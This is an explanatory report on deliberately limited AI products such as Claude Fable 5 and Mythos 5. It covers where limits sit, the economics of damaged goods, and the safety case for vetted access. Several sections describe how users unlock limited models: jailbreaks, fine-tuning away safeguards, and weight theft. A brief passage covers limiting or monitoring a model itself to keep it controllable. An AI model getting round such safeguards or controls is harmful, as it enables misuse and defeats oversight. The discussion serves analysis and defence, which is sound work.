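# Deliberately limited AI products and the problem of keeping users from unlocking them

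## What is a deliberately limited AI product?

A deliberately limited AI product is a model or service that its maker has made weaker, in general or on chosen tasks, than one it already has. For example, on 9 June 2026 the American AI company Anthropic released two products, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, that use the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anyone could buy Fable 5, but Mythos 5 went only to a small group of organisations that defend computer systems or run important infrastructure. When a Fable user's request touches on cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, usually answers it. When a Mythos user asks about cybersecurity, the stronger model answers.

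At launch, Fable 5 and Mythos 5 both cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens (tokens are the word fragments used to measure text for billing). Fable 5's limit was narrow. Anthropic reported that more than 95% of Fable sessions never switched to the weaker model, and that in those sessions Fable 5 performed effectively as well as Mythos 5. The company also planned a variant for selected biologists, with the biology and chemistry safeguards off and the cybersecurity safeguards on.

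Anthropic kept this arrangement after the first pair. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) describes one model under two names, and Gangwar (2026), in *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics*, gives the same account of who can use each version. Fable is the limited version, and Mythos is the full version, the stronger product that Anthropic holds back from most customers. "Full" is relative, since Mythos 5 had safeguards lifted in only some areas.

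### Weights, training and access

Models like these are neural networks, which are layers of simple calculating units joined by connections of different strengths. The numbers that record these strengths are the model's weights. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) explains that a training program sets the weights automatically, by repeatedly showing the network examples and adjusting the weights when the output is wrong. The main round of training runs through billions or trillions of examples, takes weeks or months, and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars.

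Fine-tuning comes next, and means training the existing model further on a comparatively small set of examples. A hospital supplier might fine-tune a general model on X-ray images. A developer might fine-tune one on dangerous requests, each paired with a refusal. Both use the same method, and so does someone who wants to undo the developer's work.

The finished weights are computer files. To use the model, someone loads them onto suitable machines and gives the model a prompt, which is an input such as a question, a document or an image. The machines then use the weights to compute an answer. Ordinary prompting does not change the weights.

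Most leading companies keep their model files private and sell hosted access, in which customers send prompts to machines the company controls and receive only the answers. Because customers never use the model directly, Bengio and colleagues distinguish the *model* from the *system*. GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, content processing, web access and other software. A company can place a limit in any part of the system. Other developers publish open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama 4 and R1 from the Chinese company DeepSeek, whose weights anyone can download and run.

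### Weaker by choice, or just weaker

Many AI products are weaker than their maker's best without being deliberately limited. DeepSeek, for instance, offers small models made by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another to copy its abilities. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Release* that one of these small copies of R1 can run on a personal computer. The copy is weaker than R1 because it is small, and DeepSeek isn't withholding the stronger model, since it published R1's weights too. Older models are also usually weaker because they were trained earlier.

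A useful test for a deliberately limited product is whether its maker could have given the same customer more for the same money and decided against it. Fable 5 meets this test because the model the customer is already paying for would give a stronger answer to a cybersecurity question, and Anthropic has to run extra software to prevent it.

Claude Opus 5, a later and cheaper Anthropic model, is harder to classify. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, it comes close to Fable 5 at half the price, and it beats Fable's best result on OSWorld 2.0, a test of how well a model operates a computer, at just over a third of the cost. On most tasks, then, it is an ordinary cheaper product, and not always a weaker one. But Anthropic also wrote that it had "intentionally avoided" training Opus 5 on cybersecurity tasks, and the model trails Mythos 5 on them. Some of that gap comes from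 Anthropic's decision, and some may come from Opus 5 being a different and cheaper model. Outsiders can measure the gap, but they mostly have to rely on the company's word for the reasons behind it.

### Three places for a limit

A developer can build a limit into a model's weights by leaving certain material out of the training data, skipping training on certain tasks, or trying to remove an ability afterwards with a kind of fine-tuning called unlearning. ITPro, a technology news site, reported that Anthropic had experimented during the training of Claude Opus 4.7 with efforts to "differentially reduce" its cybersecurity abilities, that is, to lower them without affecting its other abilities. With Opus 5, Anthropic didn't train for cybersecurity abilities.

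Anthropic found that Opus 5 identified weaknesses in software about as well as Mythos 5 but was far worse at turning them into working attacks. In its technical documentation, Anthropic attributed the model's cybersecurity skill to general gains in ability. Evidently, a model can acquire much of a skill that its developer chose not to teach, because that skill draws on others the developer does want.

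The second possible place for the limit is the service around the weights. The model keeps its ability, but other software stands between it and the customer. The main tool is the classifier, a separate AI system that reads requests or answers and flags those to be blocked. The service may refuse a flagged request or, as with Fable 5, pass it to a weaker model, called a fallback. Usage caps are also part of the service, though they limit how much a customer gets rather than how good it is. For example, Anthropic included Fable 5 in its subscription plans for only the first two weeks and planned to charge separately for it after that until it had enough computing capacity.

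Limits in the service are easy to change. When Opus 5 came out, Anthropic began sending Fable's blocked biology requests to Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8. This gave Fable's customers a stronger substitute that day without changing Fable's weights. Anthropic also made Opus 5's cybersecurity classifiers less strict than Fable's and expected them to trigger about 85% less often.

Finally, a company can restrict who may use the full version. Anthropic began with Project Glasswing, its programme for selected defenders of important software, and now lets organisations apply through verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences. Such arrangements are called trusted access. OpenAI has a similar one for its models with strong cybersecurity skills, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use*.

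In *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Toh and Jain (2026) argue that debates about releasing AI conflate the decision about how capable a system may become with the decision about who may obtain a given capability and on what terms. They want public bodies rather than developers to make the second decision. The bottom tier would be broadly open and offer deliberately modest models for learning, while the top tier would give vetted organisations recorded access. Access rules determine which customers face a product's other limits, but they don't weaken the model itself. They can also fail without a technical attack, for instance if a vetted user lends out an account.

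One product can have limits in all three places. Anthropic didn't train Opus 5 on cybersecurity tasks, its classifiers block requests to write attacks, and verified organisations get a version with fewer restrictions. Lifting the classifiers gives those organisations the rest of Opus 5's abilities, but it doesn't give them access to Mythos 5, which is much more capable at this kind of work.

### Latent and absent abilities

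Suppose a company has a translation model and wants to charge extra for Welsh. It could fine-tune the existing model on a few thousand examples of politely refusing requests for Welsh. Or it could remove all the Welsh from the training data and train a new model from scratch. A customer who types in a Welsh sentence gets nothing useful from either model, and the two products might look much the same from the outside.

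The two models are very different inside. In the model that refuses, the ability to use Welsh is latent, meaning that it is present in the weights but hidden or blocked. Users can't unlock Welsh in the model trained without it because the ability is absent.

An attacker's task depends on whether the ability is latent or absent. If it is latent, the company has already collected the texts and paid for the training, so the attacker only has to get past a block, whether by finding an input that the refusal training didn't cover or by altering the weights a little. If it is absent, the attacker has to find Welsh texts, pay for the computing, and know enough to tell whether the result is any good. That would be a nuisance for Welsh, but it could be close to impossible for knowledge that is scarce or secret.

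The distinction between latent and absent abilities is less clear in real cases. A model trained without Welsh pages may still have had Welsh place names, English books about Celtic grammar and a fair amount of Breton in its training data, so a little extra training improves its Welsh more than one would expect. Opus 5's skill at finding software weaknesses seems to be an example of this. The distinction is even less clear with unlearning, which is meant to make a latent ability absent. Bengio and colleagues report that current methods can be fragile, which suggests that some apparent removal only hides the ability more deeply. An ordinary test can't show whether a missing ability is latent or absent, since the model can fail in either case.

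Fable 5 certainly has these abilities in latent form, because Mythos 5 is the same model and displays them. Instead of letting Fable 5 handle risky requests, the fallback sends them to Opus 4.8, which, Axios reported, lacks the reasoning ability to complete them. A user who then gets past Opus 4.8's own refusals gains little.

### Sending prompts and holding the weights

A person with hosted access can only send the model prompts, so unlocking it means finding a way of prompting, known as a jailbreak, that gets past the safeguards. The word came to AI from phones, where people had long been getting round the restrictions on devices like the iPhone (Fortune, 2023).

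An attacker in this position has to use the model through the company's own systems. According to Toh and Jain, the host can respond by monitoring usage, limiting the rate of requests, investigating abuse, cutting off an account, updating the safeguards, or withdrawing the model. A jailbreak may therefore stop working within days, and the person who found it may lose their account. With the launch of Fable 5, Anthropic began keeping all traffic on its strongest models for 30 days, partly to detect new jailbreaks and attacks spread over many requests.

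Classifiers and usage caps are part of the service, so a downloaded model runs without them unless the new owner installs some. Rules on access no longer have any effect. Only limits in the weights remain, and the owner can try to remove those by fine-tuning, in private and for as long as it takes. The developer cannot recall the files. For this reason, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) holds that a worst-case assessment of an open-weight model has to consider the harm it could do after malicious fine-tuning, as well as its behaviour at release.

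Someone who has a model's weights may still be unable to run it. Solaiman and colleagues calculated in early 2025 that running the largest Llama 3.1 model on one's own hardware took at least eight high-end chips, which cost about $200,000, not including servers. Renting machines is often easier, and small models need much less hardware, but the cost of running the largest models does exclude some people.

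What an attacker must do depends on both the state of the ability and the kind of access:

| | Hosted access | Possession of the weights |
|---|---|---|
| **Latent ability** | Find a prompt that gets past the safeguards, under the company's eye | Alter the model until the block gives way |
| **Absent ability** | Supply the missing knowledge, or look for another model | Train the ability in, with one's own data and computing power |

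Some companies offer an option between hosted and downloadable models, letting customers change a model's behaviour by fine-tuning it through the hosted service without receiving the files. Researchers have stripped safeguards from a closed model this way, but Toh and Jain point out that the provider can detect such an attack and revoke the result, which nobody can do with a downloaded copy.

Theft would move an attacker from the left column to the right in one step. This would be especially serious for Fable 5 because it shares a model with Mythos, so a thief who took Fable's weights would also have the weights behind Mythos, without the classifiers. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, but they cite research suggesting that AI data centres may be unable to withstand the most sophisticated and best-funded attackers.

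## Why would a company sell less than it has?

A company can earn more by charging some customers more than others, and selling a deliberately worse version helps it do that, even when that version costs just as much to supply. Economists worked this out from railways, printers and computer chips before anyone sold access to an AI model. The explanation accounts for a lot of software pricing, but it fits the best-known limited version in AI rather badly, because Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5 at the same price.

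### Damaged goods

*Damaged Goods* (Deneckere and McAfee, 1996) observes that manufacturers sometimes damage part of their own output in order to price discriminate, or charge customers different prices according to what they will pay. One of its cases is the IBM LaserPrinter E, a cheaper version of an office printer that printed five pages a minute instead of ten. *Versioning Information Goods* (Varian, 1997) explains that the two machines were identical except for a chip in the E that made it wait. IBM was therefore paying for an extra part to make the printer slower. An American computer magazine discovered what IBM had done, according to the University of Groningen's *Damaged goods* (2017).

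Another case is Intel's 486SX processor of 1991. The standard 486DX had a floating-point unit, a circuit for fast arithmetic with fractional numbers, which engineers needed but people writing letters did not. The first 486SX chips had the same circuit, but Intel had disabled it. Tredennick (1991), writing in the trade newsletter *Microprocessor Report*, gave the prices as $588 for the DX and $258 for the SX. Customers who later wanted the missing arithmetic could add a 487SX for $799, which was a complete 486 that took over from the existing chip. Those who upgraded this way therefore paid $1,057 in total for what they could have bought for $588. Tredennick called the scheme "blatantly avaricious", but the 486SX sold well. From 1992 Intel saved money by leaving the circuit out of the SX altogether, so the ability was now absent rather than latent.

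The practice is much older than computers. Varian quotes the nineteenth-century French economist Dupuit on why railway companies ran third-class carriages without roofs. Roofs would have cost very little, but the companies left them off, Dupuit wrote, to stop passengers who could afford second class from travelling third. He wrote that the company hits the poor "not because it wants to hurt them, but to frighten the ...". A damaged good has flaws that matter most to the customers its seller wants to keep from buying it.

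Outsiders can find it hard to tell whether a company is deliberately limiting a product. Several consultants told McAfee that FedEx held back its second-day packages so that customers who would settle for a good chance of next-day delivery wouldn't choose the cheaper service. To check, he posted a next-day and a second-day package from Pasadena to each of four destinations on 22 March 2006, as he describes in *Pricing Damaged Goods* (2007). FedEx kept three of the four second-day packages in Los Angeles for a day and then shipped them in one day. McAfee called the results mixed and concluded only that FedEx may sometimes reduce the quality of its slower service.

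### Letting customers sort themselves

A company that sells financial news to both investment houses and schools can charge the investment houses more, but a seller usually can't tell how much each customer is willing to pay. In *Versioning*, Shapiro and Varian (1998) describe how a company can instead offer several versions at different prices, designed so that customers willing to pay more choose the expensive one. Versioning includes both damaged goods and products that differ for ordinary reasons.

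Suppose an AI company has 100 possible customers, each of whom will buy one subscription or none. Forty are specialists who want the model for difficult professional work, and 60 are casual users who mostly want help with letters and homework. The example is modeled on one in Shapiro and Varian's notes, with different figures and with running costs added. The limited version costs slightly more to run than the full one, because the company also has to run the software that limits it. Hahn, in a paper on damaged goods that last for years, notes that firms damage products even when the damaged version costs more to make.

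| | Worth to each specialist | Worth to each casual user | Cost of serving one user |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Full version** | 100 | 35 | 5 |
| **Limited version** | 40 | 30 | 6 |

Suppose the company sells only the full version. If it charges 100, only the specialists buy, and it earns 40 × (100 − 5) = 3,800. To also attract the casual users, it would have to cut the price to 35 for everybody, and it would earn 100 × (35 − 5) = 3,000. So it charges 100, and the casual users don't buy.

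Now the company adds the limited version at 30, which is the most a casual user will pay. It can't leave the full version at 100, because specialists would gain nothing by buying it but would gain 10 by buying the limited version, which is worth 40 to them. To keep them on the full version, the company has to offer them a gain of 10 there too, so it cuts the price to 90. (At exactly 90 they have no reason to prefer either version, so assume they take the full one.) The company now earns 40 × (90 − 5) from specialists and 60 × (30 − 6) from casual users, or 4,840 altogether.

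No buyer is worse off. Each specialist pays 10 less than before, and the casual users get something worth exactly what they pay for it. If prices were 29 and 89 instead, the casual users would gain too, and the company would still earn 4,740. Deneckere and McAfee showed that damaging a product can be a Pareto improvement, a change that benefits some people and harms nobody.

But selling a limited version isn't always profitable. In the example, a casual user who takes the limited version loses only a seventh of the full version's value, while a specialist loses three-fifths. McAfee proved that the scheme is profitable because of this difference. If both versions cost the same to supply and every customer values the limited one at the same fraction of the full one, a company never gains by selling it. More precisely, profitability depends on the limited version's value to a customer minus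 its cost, divided by the same figure for the full version. Selling both is profitable if this ratio falls as customers' valuations rise, at least around the price the company would charge for the full version alone.

To see why, suppose the casual users, like the specialists, valued the limited version at 40% of the full one, which comes to 14. The company would have to sell it for 14 and cut the price of the full version to 74 to stop the specialists from switching. It would earn 3,240, less than the 3,800 it can earn without a limited version. In McAfee's account, the ideal damaged good gives people with little to spend most of what they want and gives the big spenders as little as possible.

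### When users can unlock the limited version

All of this assumes that a specialist who buys the limited version can't turn it into the full one. Suppose instead that any user can do so at a cost of *k*, counting time and effort as well as money. A specialist can then get the full version for 30 + *k*, so the most the company can charge for it is 30 + *k* or the earlier limit of 90, whichever is lower.

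When *k* is below 60, the company earns 40 × (30 + *k* − 5) from the specialists and 1,440 from the casual users, for a total of 2,440 + 40*k*. Selling only the full version still earns 3,800, so selling both is better only if *k* exceeds 34.

| Cost of unlocking (*k*) | Highest price for the full version | Earnings from selling both | The company's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 2,840 | Sell only the full version, at 100 |
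| 30 | 60 | 3,640 | Sell only the full version, at 100 |
| 40 | 70 | 4,040 | Sell both |
| 50 | 80 | 4,440 | Sell both |
| 60 or more | 90 | 4,840 | Sell both |

Nobody in this example unlocks anything, because the company lowers its price to prevent it. Whether that helps customers depends on *k*, the cost of unlocking. If unlocking costs 40, each specialist pays 70 instead of 90. If it costs 30, the company withdraws the limited version, the specialists go back to paying 100, and the casual users again have nothing.

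A company that limits a product for profit thus needs to make unlocking costly, but doesn't need to make it impossible. Once *k* reaches 60, strengthening the lock further earns the company nothing more.

Real customers also differ in how easily they can unlock the limited version. Suppose a few of the specialists can do it for free and the others can't do it at all. If the company keeps its prices at 90 and 30, it loses 61 on each specialist who buys the limited version and unlocks it. Up to 17 of the 40 specialists can do this before the company would be better off withdrawing that version.

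Sharp may have been counting on something similar. McAfee describes a Sharp DVD player, sold in the United States, that could play European discs but came with a remote control whose plastic cover hid the necessary button. Enthusiasts cut a hole in the cover, which cost them almost nothing. But other owners had to hear about the trick first, and Americans who seldom travelled had little use for European discs anyway.

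A company can tolerate much less unlocking when a limit is meant to prevent serious harm. It can absorb a few lost sales, but one person who unlocks help with a weapon could do damage far greater than the price of a subscription.

### What AI companies charge

Fable 5 looks at first like a textbook damaged good. Varian advised sellers of information to design for the top of the market first and then remove features for everyone else. Anthropic's releases fit this order, since the restricted Mythos Preview came out two months before Fable. The limit also comes close to McAfee's ideal, because most customers hardly notice it while security professionals lose what they would pay most for. Anthropic could have charged those professionals several times as much for Mythos 5.

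Anthropic charged the same price per token for both models, less than half that of Mythos Preview. The vetted organisations that moved up to Mythos 5 therefore got a large price cut, while other customers couldn't buy it at any price. This is hard to reconcile with price discrimination, because a seller of damaged goods wants everyone who can afford the full version to choose it.

Claude Opus 5 is different because it sells for half of Fable's price, probably because it takes less computing to run, although the price alone can't prove this. It also seems too capable to be a deliberately weakened Fable. Anthropic reported that on CursorBench 3.2, a test of programming, Opus 5 came within 0.5% of Fable 5's best score at half the cost per task. Professional programmers are among the customers with the most to spend on AI, and they lose almost nothing here by choosing the cheaper model. A deliberately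 limited product, like IBM's cheap printer, has to be noticeably worse so that such customers still buy the full version.

Anthropic also sells speed. In Fast mode, Opus 5 runs at about 2.5 times its default speed for twice the price, which matches the price of Fable 5. This resembles the two IBM printers, but fast answers probably do cost more to produce, because a chip can usually serve fewer customers at once when it answers each one faster. Without knowing those costs, outsiders can't tell whether the default speed is a damaged version of Fast mode or Fast mode is expensive to run.

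The next update kept the same division between customers. Fable 5.1 went on general sale in September 2026, while Mythos 5.1 stayed with vetted partners, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). The Free Press Journal reported that Anthropic kept Fable's base price but cut the charge for cache reads, in which the model reuses text it has already processed, by 75%. This lowered a typical bill by about a quarter, and by up to 45% for customers who run the model as an agent on long tasks. The discount depends on how customers use the model and doesn't require them to accept a weaker one.

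### Too few chips

A shortage of computing capacity gives a company another reason to sell less than it has. Anthropic expected demand for Fable 5 to be very high and hard to predict. The two-week limit applied only to flat-rate subscribers, while customers who paid by the token had full access from the first day. That makes sense for a company short of chips, since flat-rate subscribers pay nothing extra for heavier use.

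Such a cap frees computing power for someone else, though it can look like damage to the customer. Slowing down the LaserPrinter E freed nothing. These caps should loosen as the company gets more chips, whereas a company that damages its product to sort its customers would have no reason to stop when it gets more.

Companies can also save capacity by answering some requests with a weaker model, but this can backfire because customers who get a poor answer may try again, and each retry uses up some of the computing saved. *The Shadow Price of Intelligence* (2026) simulates the choice for five AI providers, with three kinds of customer who differ in how often they retry. With the figures for the Chinese service Kimi, retries made every downgrade a pure loss, so the best policy was to give everybody the strong model. With DeepSeek's figures, the best policy for casual users was to run only the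 cheaper Flash model.

### Customers who are also competitors

Some of a company's customers may be building a rival product. Fable 5's classifiers therefore screen for attempts at distillation as well as for dangerous requests. At launch, Anthropic also limited the model's help with developing other leading language models. Willison quotes the company's statement that its terms of service already forbade using Claude to develop competing models (*If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know*). Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported in *After backlash, Anthropic says its AI will now tell users* that the limit was at first invisible to users, but that Anthropic promised after a backlash to tell them when it applied.

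This isn't price discrimination either, because the company gives the rival no discount and would rather lose the sale than lift the limit for a fee. According to Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, Anthropic and OpenAI have together lost tens of billions of dollars building leading models, which other developers then distil into cheap or free alternatives. A rival's subscription is worth very little next to those losses. Anthropic's own explanation is that it doesn't want to speed up developers who might build equally risky systems without comparable safeguards.

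### Waste, lock-in and mixed motives

Many people object to damaged goods because they seem wasteful. The company spends money to make a product worse, and customers go without an ability that the company could have provided at little or no cost. Whether this is a real loss depends on what the company would have done otherwise, and in the example above, the casual users would have had nothing.

Shapiro and Varian's original figures give a worse result. Their 40 impatient customers value immediate information at 100 and delayed information at 40, while their 60 patient customers value them at 50 and 30. Running costs are zero. A seller with one version would charge 50, serve everybody and earn 5,000. With two versions, priced at 90 and 30, it earns 5,400. But the patient customers now get delayed information, even though the delay saves the seller nothing. The impatient customers each pay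 40 more for what they already had, so buyers lose 1,600 in total while the seller gains 400.

Varian's rule of thumb is that versioning probably does good if it reaches people who would otherwise go unserved, and harm if it doesn't. He adds that the conditions for everyone to gain are much stricter when there are many kinds of customer rather than two. By this rule, the case for Fable 5 depends on Anthropic's statement that it would not offer Mythos-level abilities to the public until it had strong enough safeguards. If that statement is true, most customers would otherwise have had an older model, so they gained from the limited version. If Anthropic would otherwise have released the full version, they lost.

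Another worry is that companies will limit access to their models to lock customers in. Stratechery argues that AI companies have a strong incentive to own the application in which customers do their work, because customers can switch models more easily than they can leave a tool that holds all their projects. It expects Anthropic to restrict direct access to its models over time, citing safety, and to offer more of their abilities through its own products. Discussing web browsers in 1997, Varian made the related point that a seller who controls the software used to view its product can more easily adjust the quality for different customers.

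Subscriptions already draw people into these applications. Stratechery cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that a $200 Claude plan provides $8,000 worth of tokens, and OpenAI's equivalent provides $14,000 worth. The Claude plan's 40-to-1 discount is much larger than the price difference between Fable 5 and Opus 5. The company is giving customers more than they pay for in order to win their loyalty and, Stratechery suggests, to get data on how they use the models.

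Competition limits how far a company can take advantage of its customers in this way. McAfee points out that selling damaged goods requires market power, because in a competitive market with equal costs, sellers would offer only the undamaged version. Anthropic has rivals, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, says some of them use the strictness of its biology safeguards as a selling point. A customer who dislikes a limit can switch if another company offers the missing ability, though lock-in can make switching too much trouble.

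The most common suspicion is that companies present commercial decisions as safety measures. Stratechery calls it "the most beautiful coincidence in the world" that Anthropic's policy changes all turn out to be good for business. It thinks Anthropic believes its own reasons, and compares it to Apple, which has always described self-serving decisions as good for users and has often been right. One of its examples is Anthropic's policy of keeping customers' traffic for 30 days. Anthropic says it won't train new models on this data, but Stratechery suspects it eventually will, because the data is so valuable.

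In October 2026, Amodei answered a similar critic by listing nine decisions that he said had hurt Anthropic commercially. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports his account of the first Mythos-class models, which the company had in February but did not release generally until June, when it had stronger cybersecurity safeguards. Amodei wrote that by waiting, Anthropic had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". This is the company's own estimate, and a company short of computing capacity might have had to wait a while anyway.

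Still, the prices give Amodei some support. If Anthropic were limiting Fable 5 to make money, it would probably charge customers to lift the limit, but it vets them instead. It may still profit indirectly. Cynics see the warnings about Mythos as marketing, and calling a model too dangerous to sell does make it sound valuable. The limit on helping rival developers is harder to defend with this evidence, because a company would have imposed it whether it was worried about safety or only about its market share.

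## What is the safety argument for giving the public less than vetted users?

Anthropic says in *Claude Mythos 5.2* that it limits Fable because its best models are now good enough at cybersecurity and biology to help people carry out cyberattacks or make dangerous weapons.

The argument is that some abilities can be used for good or harm, better models give more help to people who mean harm, most customers don't need the dangerous abilities, and the people who protect everyone else benefit from having them first. It is stronger for cybersecurity than for biology, and it weakens as other developers catch up.

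### The four steps

An ability is dual use if it is useful for both legitimate and harmful purposes. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user who asks a model to "find vulnerabilities in my code", meaning flaws that an attacker could use. The user might be a programmer who wants to repair her own software, or someone who has stolen the code and wants to break into the systems that run it. In biology, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that Mythos 5.1 designed proteins that attach to a chosen target, an early step in making many medicines. Nearly half of its designs worked, compared with a typical 10 to 15%. Anthropic thinks the same skills could help someone do harm.

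This step assumes that a company often can't judge a request by its wording. If it could, it would block the harmful requests and wouldn't need to vet anybody.

Uplift is what a model adds to a person's ability to do harm, beyond the tools already available. Anthropic has run controlled trials in which participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while the other also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The uplift is the difference between the two groups' results. A model that only repeats what a search engine would find adds very little, so there is little reason to limit it. The argument assumes that better models will supply what would-be attackers lack. That is plausible for knowledge, but making a weapon also takes materials and practical skill, which a written plan doesn't test.

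The evidence is more direct for cyberattacks, since testers can run the attack and see whether it works. Axios reported that Mythos took 31 minutes to write a working attack on an already disclosed flaw in the core of Windows. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes how the company's Astra model found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and turned them into an attack that ran commands on the host computer. OpenAI concluded that Astra could do such things across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step, and rated it "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first of its models to receive that rating. A model that needs so little guidance could give a beginner abilities that used to take years to learn.

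Most customers never ask for any of this, but the limits still make the product somewhat less useful to ordinary users. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming, Anthropic scored Fable 5.1 at 55.8% and Mythos 5.1, the same model with looser safeguards, at 60.9%. On a test of scientific computing, the newer Fable 5.2 trailed Mythos 5.2 by less than one percentage point. Some users lose more than these averages suggest. Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* confirms that Fable blocks professional questions about biology and drug development, and getting answers to those questions may be most of the reason a drug researcher would buy it. The argument therefore assumes that the company can keep its limits narrow and give the few people who lose a lot another way to get access.

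Finally, defenders benefit if they get a new capability before attackers do. Once a defender fixes a software flaw, no attacker can exploit it, including those who hadn't found it yet. A head start lets defenders fix the flaws that a new model can find before attackers have a model as good.

How much a head start helps depends on how quickly makers publish repairs and users install them. Suppose a new model can find 100 flaws in a widely used program, and the program's makers get the model eight weeks before attackers have anything comparable. If the makers publish repairs for ten flaws a week, they will have repaired 80 by the time attackers catch up. But if users take four weeks to install each repair, only the first 40 repairs will be protecting anyone, and attackers can still use 60 flaws. Forty of these may even be easier to attack than before, because a published repair shows attackers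 where to look, and Mythos's 31-minute attack on Windows suggests that users have little time to install it. The head start still helps a lot, since attackers could otherwise use all 100 flaws.

A lead of a few months is worth much less in biology than in software, because biology has no close equivalent of a software update. Early access might help a research group design a treatment sooner, but someone would still have to test it, manufacture it and get it to patients. The case for limiting the public's access to AI help with biology rests mostly on the danger of misuse, and vetted access mainly spares legitimate researchers from limits meant for other people.

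### Artificial stupidity and GPT-2

Researchers proposed making AI deliberately weaker well before these products existed, but some were worried about a different danger. In *Building Safer AGI by Introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018), Michaël Trazzi and Roman Yampolskiy considered artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical system that could do any intellectual task a person can. They called an AI artificially stupid at a task if its makers had deliberately limited it to human ability at it. They recommended restricting an AGI's computing power and memory and giving it some of the limits of human thinking, so that it wouldn't far outstrip the people in charge of it.

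Their aim was to keep the AI itself controllable, so the limits would have to apply to every copy, including the developer's own. Keeping a full version for trusted customers would defeat the purpose. Fable's limits, by contrast, protect against misuse by customers and don't restrain the model that Anthropic runs internally. OpenAI treats these as separate problems with Astra. It restricts access to guard against malicious users, and uses further training and monitoring to guard against unauthorised harmful actions by the model.

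The first well-known case of a company holding back a language model for fear of misuse was OpenAI's GPT-2, a text generator with 1.5 billion weights. When OpenAI announced it in February 2019, it published only a much smaller version because it worried that people would use the largest one to write fake news, impersonate others and automate spam. OpenAI published bigger versions in May and August and the largest in November, by which time it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Two graduates of Brown University had already published their own copy of the largest model in August, using about $50,000 worth of cloud computing.

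OpenAI also let some research groups study the larger versions early, an arrangement similar to later programmes for vetted users. But GPT-2's limited versions were separate, smaller models, so users had nothing to unlock. The limit was also temporary, since anyone could download the full version after nine months. The lack of visible misuse led many people to think that OpenAI had exaggerated the danger. That lack of misuse is less useful for judging whether limiting access works, because a model that weak might have done little harm however OpenAI released it.

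### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not put it on general sale. Anthropic gave the model to companies including Amazon, Apple and Microsoft so that they could prepare their defences, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic is giving companies ... access to its unreleased Claude Mythos model*. This was part of Project Glasswing, which began with about 50 partners. Anthropic presented the restriction as temporary, to last until its safeguards were good enough.

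Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that within about two months the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. This is good evidence that defenders can use early access, but weaker evidence that they are safer, because the figure counts flaws found rather than flaws repaired. The findings also add to the work of deciding what to deal with first, which SecurityBrief, a trade news site, says is increasingly the difficulty for teams facing thousands or millions of alerts.

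In June Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations in more than fifteen countries. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026), they included power, water, healthcare and communications companies, and the Financial Times reported that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency had also received access.

Anthropic has since found a way to share some of the model's benefits without giving customers direct access to it. *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced that Mythos 5 would power Claude Security, a product that scans a customer's code for flaws and suggests repairs for a person to review. The customer gets the results but can't give Mythos other instructions. The company also set up a $35 million fund for securing open-source software, which anyone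 may use and volunteers often maintain. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026) specifies that the fund consists of credits for using Claude, which help volunteers find and repair flaws but don't pay for their time.

### How to qualify for Mythos

Security workers now apply for access through a standing scheme, and Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out its rules. Until October 2026, the scheme had a single level of access and covered only weaker models. It now has three tiers, all of which include Mythos 5.2.

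| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Work it unlocks** | Analysing malicious software, responding to attacks, confirming flaws | Authorised break-in tests, writing attack tools | Authorised attacks on systems such as power grids and flight software |
| **Who can apply** | Individuals and organisations | Organisations | Organisations |
| **Approved users** | No default limit for organisations | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
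| **Target for a decision** | Two days | Two weeks | None |

Anthropic's product page describes Mythos 5.2 as a model for vetted organisations, but under these rules independent researchers can also get it if they have a paid subscription, provide a passport or similar document, and explain their work.

The checks get stricter with each tier. A company that tests other firms' defences can qualify for Red Team Access by showing a recognised accreditation or public credit for a flaw it recently reported. Smaller firms without such proof need a business registration at least a year old, two testers with professional certificates, and a document from recent work. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for Specialized Access, and applicants have to explain what the tier below doesn't let them do.

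Organisations must also attest that their security is good enough. For Defense Access, they must ask staff for a second proof of identity besides a password and replace, at least every seven days, the digital keys that their software uses to reach Claude. From 15 December 2026, Anthropic will no longer accept long-lived keys of any kind for this tier. Red Team Access adds background checks and devices that the organisation controls. These demands make sense because someone who steals a vetted account doesn't need a jailbreak.

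In return for looser safeguards, participants accept monitoring. Their traffic is stored for 30 days by default, and Anthropic's staff may review requests that automated systems flag. Some customers with an existing exemption can avoid this storage, and Anthropic is preparing a system that would keep the data in the customer's own cloud storage instead. Even approved users may not use the models for extortion, denial-of-service attacks (which overload a system until it stops working) or physical damage, and the biology safeguards stay on in every tier.

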